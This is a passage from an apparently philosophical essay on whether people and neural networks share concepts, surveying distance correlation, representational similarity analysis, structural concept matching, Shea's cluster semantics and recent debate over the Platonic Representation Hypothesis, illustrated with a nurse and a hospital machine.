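- The "sequential" encoding left out the readings and gave each sample a serial number from 001 to 627, with one input for each digit.

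Even the serial numbers contained some information about colour, because the database listed the samples by colour, starting with 115 reds and 120 yellows. But they also put some samples strangely close together. Sample 345 is as close to sample 245 as sample 244 is, because each differs from 245 by one in a single digit.

Laakso and Cottrell trained five networks on each encoding, each with three hidden units and different random starting weights. They then presented all 627 samples to the trained networks and correlated the networks' distances, 196,251 per network. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 across the real, binary and gaussian encodings. Correlations between these networks and the sequential ones were somewhat lower.

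The high scores across encodings are less impressive than they look, because three of the four "species" had similar senses to begin with. When Laakso and Cottrell applied their measure to the raw inputs, the real and gaussian encodings had a correlation of nearly 1, and the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with each of them. They had expected the encodings to differ, since the raw inputs didn't group colours as people do. Training did raise the binary networks' correlation with the other two, from about 0.6 to above 0.8 in the hidden layer. Only the sequential encoding was almost unrelated to the rest at the input, so it is the real test of whether different senses can lead to the same concepts.

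The second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten, using the real encoding (now with all 61 readings) and a version of the sequential one. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the colours. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for each encoding. The correlation between hidden layer and input averaged only 0.232 for the real encoding and 0.333 for the sequential one, so the hidden layers had not simply copied the inputs. Networks of different sizes had rearranged the samples in nearly the same way.

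But the correlation between networks with the real encoding and networks with the sequential encoding was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think this was most likely because they trained the networks for less time than in the first experiment. That may be right, but they didn't train the same networks for longer to check. Their hardest case has one fairly encouraging result and one poor one.

We should also expect some agreement simply because the networks had learned the same five labels. If two networks both put samples of the same colour close together and samples of different colours far apart, their lists of distances will agree to some extent, even if one has purple next to red and the other has it next to blue. Full agreement isn't guaranteed, though, because an output unit only needs to separate the reds from the rest, and the reds can be spread out or bunched up, with any other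 colour as their neighbour. Shea cites work by Dawson and colleagues from 2000 in which networks trained on one task seem to have arrived at quite different arrangements.

In a survey of ways to compare neural networks, Strohmaier and Lemmerich distinguish representational similarity (similarity of activations) from functional similarity (similarity of outputs). The real and sequential networks in the second experiment had learned the same task but had quite different activations. The nurse and the machine on the ward could likewise sort every case into "harm" or "no harm" in the same way, yet arrange the cases differently in their internal representations.

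Shea gives some reason to be more optimistic about the later paper. He reports that all the networks with at least three hidden units scored highly against one another on the ranking test, whatever their input encoding, although the encodings themselves did not. If so, the agreement came from learning and was not already in the inputs. Townsend (2023) has since extended the 2000 method to a broad range of other networks. Researchers also compare modern networks using newer scores, such as centred kernel alignment and nearest-neighbour overlap.

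Shea argues that a high score on the ranking test is enough to show that two networks trained on the same task have states with the same content, but that a low score doesn't show that they lack it. Two networks might have the same five clusters, one for each colour, but arrange them differently in space, and so get a low score even though each had a state for red. If he is right, a low score for the nurse and the machine wouldn't tell us whether they share HARM, and we would have to look at what falls into each one's cluster.

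The main limit on applying these experiments to the nurse and the machine is that the networks had so much in common. They learned from the same samples and used the same five labels. Shea notes that Laakso and Cottrell restrict their test to systems that respond to the same samples with the same outputs. The nurse and the machine learned about harm in very different ways. Laakso and Cottrell answer the objection that such comparisons are impossible by showing that we can get a meaningful number without matching the axes, but we can't infer from their results what the number would be for a person and a machine.

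### The same method in psychology and neuroscience

Psychologists had been working on a similar idea since 1970, when Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman proposed second-order isomorphism. *Renewing the respect for similarity* contrasts this with the first-order kind, in which each representation resembles the thing it represents. It is hard to see how a pattern of brain activity could resemble a cat. But the brain's state for cats can be closer to its state for dogs than to its state for teapots, just as cats are more like dogs than like teapots. The match is then between two sets of relations, so it concerns "relations among relations", as *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* puts it.

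Shepard was interested in how relations in the mind match relations among objects, either in the world or as people perceive them, while Laakso and Cottrell compared one network with another. Both comparisons work the same way because each involves two sets of relations among the same items. In 1998, the year of Laakso and Cottrell's first paper, the computer scientist Shimon Edelman published a long article on similarity and representation in vision.

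Edelman and colleagues also looked for such relations in the brain, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood flow in thousands of small blocks of tissue. *Examining Similarity Structure* reports that the arrangement of object categories derived from activity in the human visual cortex was close to the one derived from people's judgements of similarity. With unfamiliar shapes, the arrangement in one visual region again resembled people's judgements more than the pixel-by-pixel similarity of the images. This is better evidence for Churchland than the colour networks, because the distances between brain states correspond to what people find similar and not just to the physical input.

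Neuroscientists adopted the method more widely after Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) gave it a name and a general form in *Representational Similarity Analysis*. Their problem was much like Fodor and Lepore's. They wanted to compare computer models with measurements of brain activity, but a unit in a model doesn't correspond to any particular neuron or block of tissue in a scan. Comparing distances avoids having to find a correspondence. Kriegeskorte and Kievit, in *Representational geometry*, set out a procedure with much the same steps as distance correlation. Researchers put the distances for each brain region, model or set of human judgements into a table, called a representational dissimilarity matrix, and then compare the tables.

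The main differences from Laakso and Cottrell's method are in the choice of measures. Researchers often define the difference between two patterns as one minus their correlation, so the region's overall level of activity doesn't affect the result. When they can't assume a linear relation, they often correlate the ranks of the entries, much as Laakso and Cottrell came to do.

Kriegeskorte and Kievit also describe how to check that a score isn't due to chance, by shuffling the stimulus labels at random many times and seeing how often the shuffled data do as well. Exchanging PAIN and PROFIT was one such shuffle. With four concepts there are only 24 ways to assign the labels. The correct one scores highest, but six of the 24 score 0.88 or more. With 50 concepts there would be vastly more possible assignments, and a wrong one would be much less likely to come close by luck.

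The method has let researchers make comparisons that would otherwise be very difficult. *Representational maps in the brain* describes how Kriegeskorte and co-workers showed people and monkeys pictures of animate and inanimate objects. They measured the people's brains with fMRI and the monkeys' with electrodes in single neurons. They could compare the two species despite the different measurements because each had a dissimilarity matrix for the pictures. According to *The topology of representational geometry*, other papers had cited the 2008 article more than 3,300 times by 2025.

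Kriegeskorte and Kievit also explain why distances can be more informative than successful sorting. They draw ten imaginary arrangements of points from two categories, and in several of them a simple boundary separates the categories. In one of these, each item keeps a distinct position. In another, all the items in a category coincide, leaving only the difference between the categories. The machine might be like the second case and have one state for every kind of harm, while the nurse has different states for a bruise and a death. Both would classify either one as harm, but the machine could not use its state for harm to decide which patient to help first. A table of distances would show this problem in advance.

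Kriegeskorte and Kievit list goals and planned actions among the contents that brain activity might represent, so in principle researchers could use the method on goals. When they wrote in 2013, most of the work was on vision. Stimuli are easier to choose for vision than for goals, because a researcher can show the same photograph to a person, a monkey and a network. Researchers would have to describe a goal like preventing harm in words, and the nurse and the machine learned language in very different ways.

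Churchland thought Laakso and Cottrell had given "a decisive answer" to the 1992 challenge. Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that the axes of an activation space stand for neurons, not properties, so a method for matching brain states does not yet match what those states mean.

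## Whether matching activation patterns means matching content

Fodor and Lepore think Churchland mistook similar activation patterns for similar concepts because he confused two kinds of space. The axes of a semantic space, such as Churchland's space for faces, stand for properties, while those of an activation space, such as NETtalk's, stand for units.

Fodor and Lepore had asked how people can have similar concepts if their semantic axes differ. But when Churchland announced that Laakso and Cottrell had solved the problem, he mentioned only differences in connections, sensory inputs and numbers of neurons. Fodor and Lepore conclude that he has explained only how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states. They compare this to asking how jets and diesels can both be engines, or how wooden and plastic pieces can both be pawns. These are reasonable questions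 about things we classify by function, but they have nothing in particular to do with meaning.

Physicalism, the view that mental states are physical states, doesn't imply that matching activation patterns have the same content. A physicalist may hold that two brain states of exactly the same physical kind are also the same kind of thought, but states that merely occupy corresponding positions in different brains needn't be of the same physical kind. Suppose a researcher gives the nurse and the machine 50 sentences about patients and gets a distance correlation of 0.9. Fodor and Lepore could accept the figure and still ask why it is evidence that "harm" means something similar to both.

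### Whether the axes mean anything

Fodor and Lepore ask what gives semantic axes their meaning, how to compare minds that have different axes, and how to choose the axes in the first place. They illustrate the last question with the concept APPLE. We could place APPLE in a space of colours, since typical apples are red. We could also place RED in a space of fruits, by its closeness to apples. The geometry gives us no reason to prefer either. Adding more axes doesn't help, because the theory describes how concepts relate to the axes but not how the axes relate to each other. If every concept had its own axis, the theory would have nothing left to explain.

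All three questions depend on an axis having a meaning we could put into words. Fonseca, in *De uma semântica conceptual para uma neurosemântica*, argues that this idea makes no sense for networks that spread information across many units. He describes a network that Cottrell and co-workers trained to recognise faces, with about 4,096 input units, 80 hidden units and 8 output units. Together, the hidden units let the network distinguish faces almost perfectly, but none of the six whose responses Churchland showed had picked out a feature such as the width of a nose. If no single axis means anything, there is little point in asking whether the nurse's axes mean the same as the machine's.

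Churchland himself had partly accepted this by 1998. According to Fonseca, he did so because people's neurons differ too much, both in number and in what activates them, for meaningful axes to give two people similar concepts. Locating content in the arrangement of the points instead of in the axes deals with the three questions, but it doesn't show that matching arrangements have matching content.

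### Rocks that are more animate than turtles

Fodor and Lepore also have an example meant to show that the argument can't succeed. Suppose one person's semantic space has only three axes: hard to soft, black to white, and heavy to light. A second person's space has these and several more, and both people put ROCK in the same place on the axes they share. But the second person also has an axis for how animate things are, and thinks rocks are more animate than turtles. They might even have an axis for abstractness and think rocks are as abstract as the natural numbers. The smaller space fits inside the larger one, but we would hardly call their concepts of a rock similar.

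This objection works against anyone who compares only the shared axes. Fodor and Lepore read Churchland that way, but the passage they quote is about whether the points form the same shape in both spaces, and making rocks animate changes the shape. We can see this by applying distance correlation to made-up numbers. On scales from 0 to 9 for hardness, darkness and weight, ROCK is (9, 5, 7), BRICK is (8, 3, 6), TURTLE is (6, 6, 4) and CAT is (1, 5, 4). A fourth axis measures animacy, with BRICK at 0, TURTLE at 7 and CAT at 9. One person puts ROCK at 0 on this axis and another puts it at 8.

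| Pair | No animacy axis | Rocks inanimate | Rocks animate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROCK–BRICK | 2.45 | 2.45 | 8.37 |
| ROCK–TURTLE | 4.36 | 8.25 | 4.47 |
| ROCK–CAT | 8.54 | 12.41 | 8.60 |
| BRICK–TURTLE | 4.12 | 8.12 | 8.12 |
| BRICK–CAT | 7.55 | 11.75 | 11.75 |
| TURTLE–CAT | 5.10 | 5.48 | 5.48 |
| **Correlation with first column** | | **0.90** | **0.45** |

The extra axis alone lowers the score only a little. Someone who has it and thinks that rocks are lifeless still scores 0.90 against someone who lacks it. If the first person instead groups rocks with animals, the score halves, because ROCK is now much closer to TURTLE than to BRICK. So the ROCK example doesn't refute distance correlation, which reflects exactly the difference that Fodor and Lepore say Churchland would miss.

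Fodor and Lepore have a stronger argument about how to use the score. The geometry gives no reason to think that being animate matters more to the concept of a rock than distance from Guadalajara matters to the concept of Nebraska. Most of us think it does because of what we already believe about rocks and Nebraska. Fodor and Lepore make a similar point about Homer, whose concept of water was like ours as far as it went. He knew that water is wet, that people can drink it and that it freezes in winter. Whether his concept was like ours overall depends on how much weight we give to everything else we believe about water. They call this kind of comparison non-monotonic, meaning that a match can disappear as we take more into account.

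A single score can also hide a distortion in the concept we care about. In the table, ROCK belongs to three of the six pairs. In a test with 1,000 concepts, it would belong to 999 of 499,500 pairs, or 0.2%, and could move from near the bricks to near the animals with almost no effect on the score. A machine could therefore have a badly distorted concept of harm and still get an excellent overall score. A researcher interested in one goal would do better to compare only the distances from the concepts in that goal. If we use only the three distances from ROCK, the correlation in the last column falls from 0.45 to 0.26.

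Fodor and Lepore doubt that the method even matches brain states, if we classify brain states by what they do. Suppose a pattern of activity in a group of neurons makes an animal flee. If we put those neurons in a bigger brain and keep their connections to one another, the same pattern may not make the new animal flee, or do anything at all, because its effects depend on what else the neurons connect to. The developers of the ward's machine could face this problem after enlarging its network. The states of the old units might keep the same distances from one another, while the state that used to set off an alarm no longer does.

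### Matching without labels

Distance correlation pairs points by the stimulus that produced them, so a high score depends on the points having common causes as well as a common arrangement. Churchland accepted this, since by then he thought that content depends on both. Fonseca illustrates this view with two networks that learned to recognise members of four families. The family prototypes were in different places in the two networks, but they formed the same shape, and photographs of the same family activated the matching prototype in each.

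Fodor and Lepore asked why, if causes can give an axis its meaning, they can't do the same for every concept. The same question arises about points, since common causes might already tell us which ones match. But the arrangement of the points could show differences in inference that causes alone would miss. If causes alone fixed content, the nurse and the machine would have the same concept of harm as soon as the same incidents set off some state in each, even though they draw different inferences about consent.

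We can also ask whether the common causes are necessary. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, tried to match concepts across minds using only the distances between concepts within each mind. In their example, Joan thinks mushrooms grow from spores and John thinks they grow from seeds. They ask whether the two concepts of a mushroom correspond, meaning that they play equivalent roles in the two systems, rather than whether they are the same concept. Correspondence is less strict than Fodor's publicity but stricter than similarity. John's concept of an alligator may be quite similar to Joan's concept of a crocodile, but the two don't correspond because his concept of a crocodile is even more similar to hers.

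Their program receives a table of distances for each mind, with no labels to connect the tables. It works roughly like this:

1. It sets up a unit for every possible pairing of a concept in one mind with a concept in the other, and gives each unit an activation of about 0.5.
2. It raises the activation of a pairing if the two concepts are at similar distances from other concepts. The distances that count most are those to concepts that already look like a pair.
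3. It lowers the activation if either concept also has a strong pairing with something else.
4. After thousands of rounds, it accepts the pairings with an activation above 0.55.

Whether an activation rises or falls depends on αE + βR − χI. E is any outside evidence that the two concepts match, such as a shared label. R is the support from matching distances, and I is the competition from rival pairings. To test structure alone, Goldstone and Rogosky set α to 0, β to 0.4 and χ to 0.6.

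Someone who speaks English and German could rate how similar cats, dogs, lions, sharks and tortoises are, and then do the same for *Katze*, *Hund*, *Löwe*, *Hai* and *Schildkröte*. A program could then use the two sets of ratings to match the words without a dictionary.

In their simulations, they represented one mind's concepts as points placed at random in a plane, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000. They copied the points to make a second mind, moved each copy slightly at random, and checked whether the program matched every point with its own copy. They ran each condition 1,000 times. When the random movement was 0.3%, bigger systems were easier to match. The program matched every point less than half the time with three concepts, 74% of the time with five and 92% with fifteen, because each extra concept adds distances that help to identify the others. At 0.6%, it succeeded 23% of the time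 with three concepts, little better than the 17% expected from guessing. With fifteen it succeeded 17% of the time, while guessing would succeed less than once in a trillion attempts. The program also tended to get either every pair right or none.

This is good evidence that a mind's internal distances can identify its concepts, but the conditions were favorable. If the percentages are shares of the axis, 0.6% is about six points in a thousand, and the nurse and the machine surely differ by more than that. Some of the fragility comes from the program, which rates the similarity of two distances as e to the power of minus their difference. A difference of 1 gives 0.37 and a difference of 6 gives 0.002, so the program treats distances of 400 and 406 as almost wholly unlike. A more tolerant rule might work better. But the second mind was also a copy of the first, which guaranteed that a correct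 match existed, whereas two minds that learned separately might not have one.

*What makes different people alike* reports a test by Raizada and Andrew Connolly on the brain activity of six people who had looked at pictures in eight categories: bottles, cats, chairs, faces, houses, scissors, shoes and scrambled images. The researchers measured the distances between one person's eight activity patterns, ignoring which category had produced which pattern. They then tried all 40,320 ways of labelling the patterns and chose the one that best matched the labelled distances from the other people. This labelled 44 of the 48 patterns correctly. All four errors came from one person, for whom the labels for bottles and scissors were swapped, as were those for shoes and chairs. When the researchers used a different set of 473 to 1,346 brain locations for each person, they still got 42 right.

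Fodor and Lepore wrote in 1999 that there was no reason to suppose that similar brain states have similar content, under any way of mapping brains that evidence supported. In this study, the researchers matched states by their distances from one another, and the matched states were nearly always responses to the same kind of object. This is some reason to think the two similarities go together, at least for seeing eight kinds of object. *Semantic Structural Alignment of Neural Representational Spaces Enables Translation* (Zinszer et al., 2016) extended the approach to language. It reports translating words between Chinese and English by aligning the brain activity of people reading in their own languages.

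### Opposites that change places

Matching concepts by structure alone can fail badly when the structure is symmetric. Suppose a mind has just four concepts, with HARM at (−2, 0), BENEFIT at (2, 0), PATIENT at (0, 1) and TREATMENT at (0, 3). HARM and BENEFIT are both 2.24 from PATIENT and 3.61 from TREATMENT. If we swap their labels, every distance stays the same, so the correlation between the original and relabeled distances is 1. The distances therefore give a program matching this mind with an identical one no basis for pairing HARM with HARM rather than with BENEFIT.

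Adding concepts usually helps us detect an exchange of HARM and BENEFIT. If we put PAIN at (−2, −1), it is 1 from HARM and 4.12 from BENEFIT, so exchanging the two changes its distances. But if we also put RELIEF at (2, −1), we can exchange HARM with BENEFIT and PAIN with RELIEF without changing any distance. A thousand more concepts wouldn't help if each had a mirror image or lay on the line of symmetry.

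This matters for goals. Suppose the hospital's engineers find that the machine acts to minimize whatever one of its states represents, but they know only the distances between its internal states. If the space is symmetric in this way, they can't tell whether the machine is minimizing harm to patients or benefit to them. They could find out by showing it a patient with a broken hip and seeing which state becomes active. So the common cause is necessary after all, at least to tell a concept from its opposite.

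Exact symmetry is probably rare among thousands of concepts. But if measurements are noisy, near symmetry will cause the same trouble, and Raizada's exchanges of bottles with scissors may be mild cases of it. Goldstone and Rogosky say their method could match Joan's concept of a mushroom to John's, but they don't claim it would show that either concept is about mushrooms. They conclude that internal relations and connections to the world work better together, and *Connecting concepts to the world and each other* (Goldstone, Feng and Rogosky, 2005) describes a version of the program that combines them.

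### Different features, same distances

Knowing what caused each state doesn't remove every ambiguity, because one stimulus has many features. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows that two systems can respond to different features of the same stimuli and still have nearly the same distances between their states. Representational similarity analysis is the neuroscientists' version of the method, so the problem also affects comparisons between brains and AI models.

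The simplest demonstration by Dujmović and colleagues uses stimuli with just two features and two systems that compare them differently. The first system treats stimuli as similar if they are close together on a plot of the features, and the second if they lie in the same direction from the origin. For example, stimuli at (1, 1) and (5, 5) are far apart but in the same direction, so the first system separates them and the second treats them as identical. The researchers first tested both systems on a set of birds and bicycles, chosen so that stimuli close together also lay in similar directions, and found that the systems' internal distances were highly correlated. When they tested the same systems on a set of dogs and aeroplanes, for which distance and direction no longer matched, the correlation was low.

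They call the misleading high score a mimic effect and the dependence on the choice of stimuli a modulation effect. They report finding both in comparisons that use real recordings from monkey and human brains. In their view, standard controls for confounding features may not be enough, because nobody knows all the features of complex stimuli.

The same thing could easily happen on the ward. Suppose that the nurse arranges incidents by how much the patient suffers and the machine arranges them by how much the hospital could have to pay. A researcher tests them on four incidents, with made-up scores out of 10 for suffering and liability:

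- a toe stubbed on a loose tile (1 and 1)
- a bedsore that staff neglected (4 and 4)
- a hip broken in an avoidable fall (7 and 7)
- the amputation of the wrong leg (10 and 10)

The distances are identical and the correlation is 1. The researcher then replaces the bedsore and the hip with a painful skin graft that the patient asked for (8 and 0) and a leak of the patient's medical records (0 and 8). The correlation is now −0.41, although neither the nurse nor the machine has changed. Most incidents in a hospital's files could well be like the four in the list, since serious injuries tend to be expensive, so even a large sample of ordinary cases might not expose the difference. The researcher would have to suspect that liability was the relevant feature, and then look for cases where liability is high and suffering is low, or the reverse.

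Dujmović and colleagues think we shouldn't identify a system's representations with its pattern of distances. They say that most psychologists and neuroscientists take representation to be a relation between a cognitive state and something in the outside world. Fodor and Lepore make a similar complaint, but Dujmović and colleagues reach theirs from experiments. I think we should treat this objection as a limit on what one test can establish, since each new set of stimuli rules out some of the features that could have produced the match.

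### Clusters and collateral information

Philosophers call the extra things someone knows about a subject collateral information. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, identifies this as a distinct part of Fodor and Lepore's attack on Churchland, based on the fact that different people can have unrelated histories. Fonseca gives the example of a vet, who knows far more about dogs than he does. Distance correlation can compare the two without shared axes, and the vet's extra knowledge will lower the score to some extent. But we can't tell from the score whether the vet has a different concept of a dog or the same concept and more knowledge.

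Shea offers a way to tell, starting from clusters, the groups of neighbouring points that form in a hidden layer during training. He thinks people had trouble finding content in networks because they began by asking what each unit represents. Nearby points send similar activity to the next layer, whatever the connection weights, so the network treats everything in a cluster in much the same way. Networks with different weights and different numbers of units can have the same clusters.

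On Shea's account, a cluster represents the property that its samples share and that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters. The property must be relevant to the network's task, and only samples that the trained network classifies correctly count. Shea attributes content to clusters because networks often classify new samples correctly, and these samples often fall into existing clusters. He argues that this would be a remarkable coincidence unless the new samples shared some property with the old ones and the cluster tracked it. A cluster misrepresents a new sample that falls into it but lacks the property. Shea defends the approach further in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems* (2007).

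This is the kind of argument that Fodor and Lepore said Churchland lacked. It gives a reason to assign a particular content to a region of activation space without assigning any meaning to the axes. It also gives an answer to the collateral information challenge, because both Fonseca and the vet could have a cluster that dogs activate and other animals don't, however much more the vet knows.

Shea's account also helps with features that vary together. He retells a story, which the researchers never published, about a network that learned to pick out photographs containing camouflaged tanks. It failed completely on a new batch because all the original photographs with tanks had been taken in the morning and the rest in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the light. From the original photographs alone, we couldn't tell whether a cluster stood for tanks or for morning light,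 but the failure on new ones shows that it stood for light.

Some holism remains, because a cluster's content depends partly on what distinguishes it from the others. A child whose only animal clusters are for dogs and cats might group foxes with dogs, while the vet has a separate cluster for foxes, so their dog clusters wouldn't represent quite the same property. But this holism is much milder than Fodor's, since learning a new fact about dogs needn't create a new cluster or move samples between existing ones.

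In the ward example, Shea's account seems to imply that whether the machine shares the nurse's concept of harm depends on how it learned. If its developers trained it on examples in which every incision counted as a harm, its cluster for harm represents something like damage to the body, which differs from the nurse's concept. If they trained it on the nurse's own judgements and it still misjudges operations on willing patients, those cases don't count towards the cluster's content, so the machine has the nurse's concept but sometimes misapplies it. A researcher who compared only the finished systems could find the same activation patterns in both situations.

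Shea doesn't claim that this theory covers everything we call a concept. He developed it for simple networks that sort samples. A cluster in such a network means something like "this sample has the property", and it can't represent anything that isn't in front of the system. Fonseca has a similar worry about Churchland's theory, and quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's remark that responding to a stimulus is different from representing it. Someone who is remembering or planning should be able to use a concept when nothing present triggers it. The nurse's goal is mostly about harm that hasn't happened, to patients who may not have arrived yet, so a state that becomes active only when the machine detects an injury could match the nurse's state perfectly and still not be part of any goal.

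## Whether neural networks converge on the same structure

Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks were tiny and learned from the same samples. Today's networks have thousands of units per layer, and some learn only from photographs while others learn only from text. If networks this different still arrange things in similar ways, the nurse and the machine might too.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) claims that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training data and objectives, and that they converge more as they improve. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from the shadows it casts on a wall. Huh and colleagues treat photographs and sentences as two kinds of shadow, and think a network that models either kind well enough ends up modelling the things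 that cast them.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues' first reason to expect convergence is the number of tasks a network must perform. A network that only has to separate harm from no harm could arrange its cases in many ways. If it must also predict who will recover and how long that will take, far fewer arrangements work. They also expect larger networks to be more alike, because if there is a best arrangement for a given objective, two large networks are more likely than two small ones to get close to it. Finally, training tends to favour simple solutions, and they think it does so more strongly in larger networks. Without this preference, a network with billions of weights might fit the data in a needlessly complicated way that other networks don't share.

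They also describe an idealised world where they can prove that convergence happens. The world is a series of separate events, and each kind of observation matches the events one to one, so every event has exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It gives each observation a vector, and the inner product of two vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) tells it how likely the two are to occur together. In the best solution, the inner products equal, up to a constant, a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

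PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) × P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose falls and bruises each make up 1% of the observations on a ward, and 0.5% of neighbouring pairs consist of a fall and a bruise. If the two were unrelated, that figure would be 0.01%, so the PMI is log(0.5/0.01) = log 50, or about 3.9. Unrelated events have a PMI of 0.

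One network could be trained only on the photographs and another only on the sentences. Each photograph and each sentence corresponds to exactly one event, so the probabilities are the same for both networks, and so is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of every pair. The two networks therefore learn representations with the same inner products, and so the same distances between them, even though they share no inputs.

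Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't strictly cover real observations, which don't match events one to one. For example, a photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total eclipse. They suggest that two networks can agree only up to a limit set by the information their inputs share. Consistent with this, they found that vision and language models agreed more when the captions were more detailed. The nurse's rule about consent could be a hard case for the hypothesis, because a photograph of an incision doesn't show whether the patient agreed to it.

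### Pictures and captions

Two measures matter for what follows. Nearest-neighbour overlap takes each of n items, finds the k items closest to it in each network, and counts how many appear on both lists. If A(i) and B(i) are the two lists for item i, then

overlap = (1/n) × Σᵢ |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

The score is 1 if every item has the same k neighbours in both networks and 0 if no item has any neighbour in common. The score doesn't depend on how far away the neighbours are.

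Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the whole arrangement. Put the first network's activations in a table X, with a row for each item and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's average. Do the same for the second network to get Y. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. Each entry of XᵀY measures how far one unit of the first network rises and falls together with one unit of the second. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and like distance correlation it doesn't change if we rotate all the points or scale them up.

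We can apply both measures to minds A and B, the invented pair whose concepts of harm, pain, death and profit had a distance correlation of 0.99. Their CKA is also 0.99, and their overlap with k = 1 is 1, the maximum. If we again swap the labels PAIN and PROFIT in mind B, CKA falls to 0.14 and the overlap to 0.25, whereas the distance correlation became negative. A badly wrong match can therefore still get a positive score on these measures, and much of the recent dispute is about how large such scores can be.

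Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the pictures' captions to language models. If the models converge on the same structure, pictures that are close together in a vision model should have captions that are close together in a language model. To test this, they measured how much each picture's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with its caption's ten nearest neighbours. Language models that predicted text better matched the vision models more closely, and better vision models matched the language models more closely. Language models that agreed more with one vision model, DINOv2, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

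"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" argues that neural networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world. It compares 78 vision models with various designs and training data, and finds that those that did well on many visual tasks represented images in similar ways, while the weak ones varied more. It also cites experiments on model stitching, which joins the first layers of one network to the last layers of another through a small trained connection. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together a network trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise places, and the hybrid still worked well.

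The highest overlap between a vision model and a language model was only 0.16, meaning that the two models shared, on average, fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference.

### Scores that chance can produce

We can't interpret a nearest-neighbour overlap of 0.16 without knowing what two unrelated networks would score. With 1,000 items, each item has 999 possible neighbours. If the networks are unrelated, each of an item's ten nearest neighbours in the first has a 10 in 999 chance of being among its ten nearest in the second. The expected overlap is therefore 10/999, or about 0.01. In general it is k/(n − 1), for k neighbours and n items. A score of 0.16 is about sixteen times the overlap expected by chance, but still far from full agreement.

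For CKA, the chance score depends on the size of the networks, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show. Suppose two networks respond to n items with independent random numbers that have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Any unit in the first will still rise and fall slightly with any unit in the second, by luck. The square of this accidental covariance averages 1/(n − 1) for each pair of units. If the networks have dₓ and d_y units, there are dₓ × d_y pairs, and the squares add up to an expected total of

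dₓ d_y / (n − 1)

This total is the numerator of CKA, apart from a scaling factor that cancels out. The denominator also grows with the width of the networks, but more slowly. For two networks with d units each, the chance score is roughly d/(n + d). With n = 1,000 items, this gives 0.09 for networks of 100 units and 0.5 for networks of 1,000. Correlations between units in real networks usually lower the chance score, but it still rises with width. More capable language models also tend to be wider, so CKA could rise with capability even if the networks were not becoming more alike.

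Searching through layers inflates similarity scores further. Nobody knows which layer of a language model corresponds to which layer of a vision model, so researchers usually compare all of them and report the best match. Two networks with 12 and 32 layers give 384 comparisons, and the highest of 384 chance scores will be well above their average. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected excess is at most proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. They also simulated networks that produced only random numbers, and the best CKA score was consistently higher for networks with 128 layers than for networks with two.

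Their correction, called calibration, estimates the chance level by shuffling:

1. Calculate the score for the true pairing of pictures and captions, including the search for the best layers.
2. Shuffle the captions, so that each picture goes with a random caption, and repeat the whole calculation. Use the same shuffle for every layer.
3. Do this many times (200 in their simulations) and find the threshold t that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
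4. If the true score s is above t, report (s − t)/(1 − t). Otherwise report 0.

Calibration keeps a perfect score at 1 and sets any score that chance could easily produce to 0. For example, if the threshold is 0.5, a CKA of 0.55 becomes 0.1. If the threshold is 0.02, an overlap of 0.16 only falls to 0.14. (Both thresholds are invented.) Calibration also makes scores comparable between small and large networks. Kriegeskorte and Kievit also shuffled the labels, but only to test whether a score was better than chance.

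Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 pictures and captions as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 after it. For Procrustes distance, which measures how closely we can fit one set of points onto another by rotating and scaling it, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For nearest-neighbour overlap, it stayed at about 0.85. So the overall geometry still shows some trend, but a much weaker one.

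Gröger and colleagues also compared distances between close neighbours, using a version of CKA that responds mainly to short distances. After calibration, it showed no agreement between models. The models' representations increasingly match in which items are near each other, but not in how near they are. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on shared neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim than Huh and colleagues', because networks can have the same neighbours without having the same overall geometry, but not the reverse.

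### Neighbours and distances

According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026), Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap compares small neighbourhoods and ignores the size of distances, while CKA compares the whole arrangement and takes the size of distances into account. Either difference could explain why the two measures gave different results.

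To separate them, You and colleagues needed a measure that covers the whole arrangement but ignores how long the distances are. They used the minimum spanning tree, which connects all 1,024 items with the smallest possible total length of links. For each pair of models, they built a tree from each model's distances and counted the links the two trees shared. They calibrated the scores with Gröger and colleagues' method. All 204 pairs scored above chance, and the overlap generally increased with the size of the models. They concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

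Much of the tree reflects local structure, though, because it always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour. At least half of the tree's links therefore join an item to its nearest neighbour. Across the 204 pairs, the rank correlation between tree overlap and nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968, partly because of how the two measures work.

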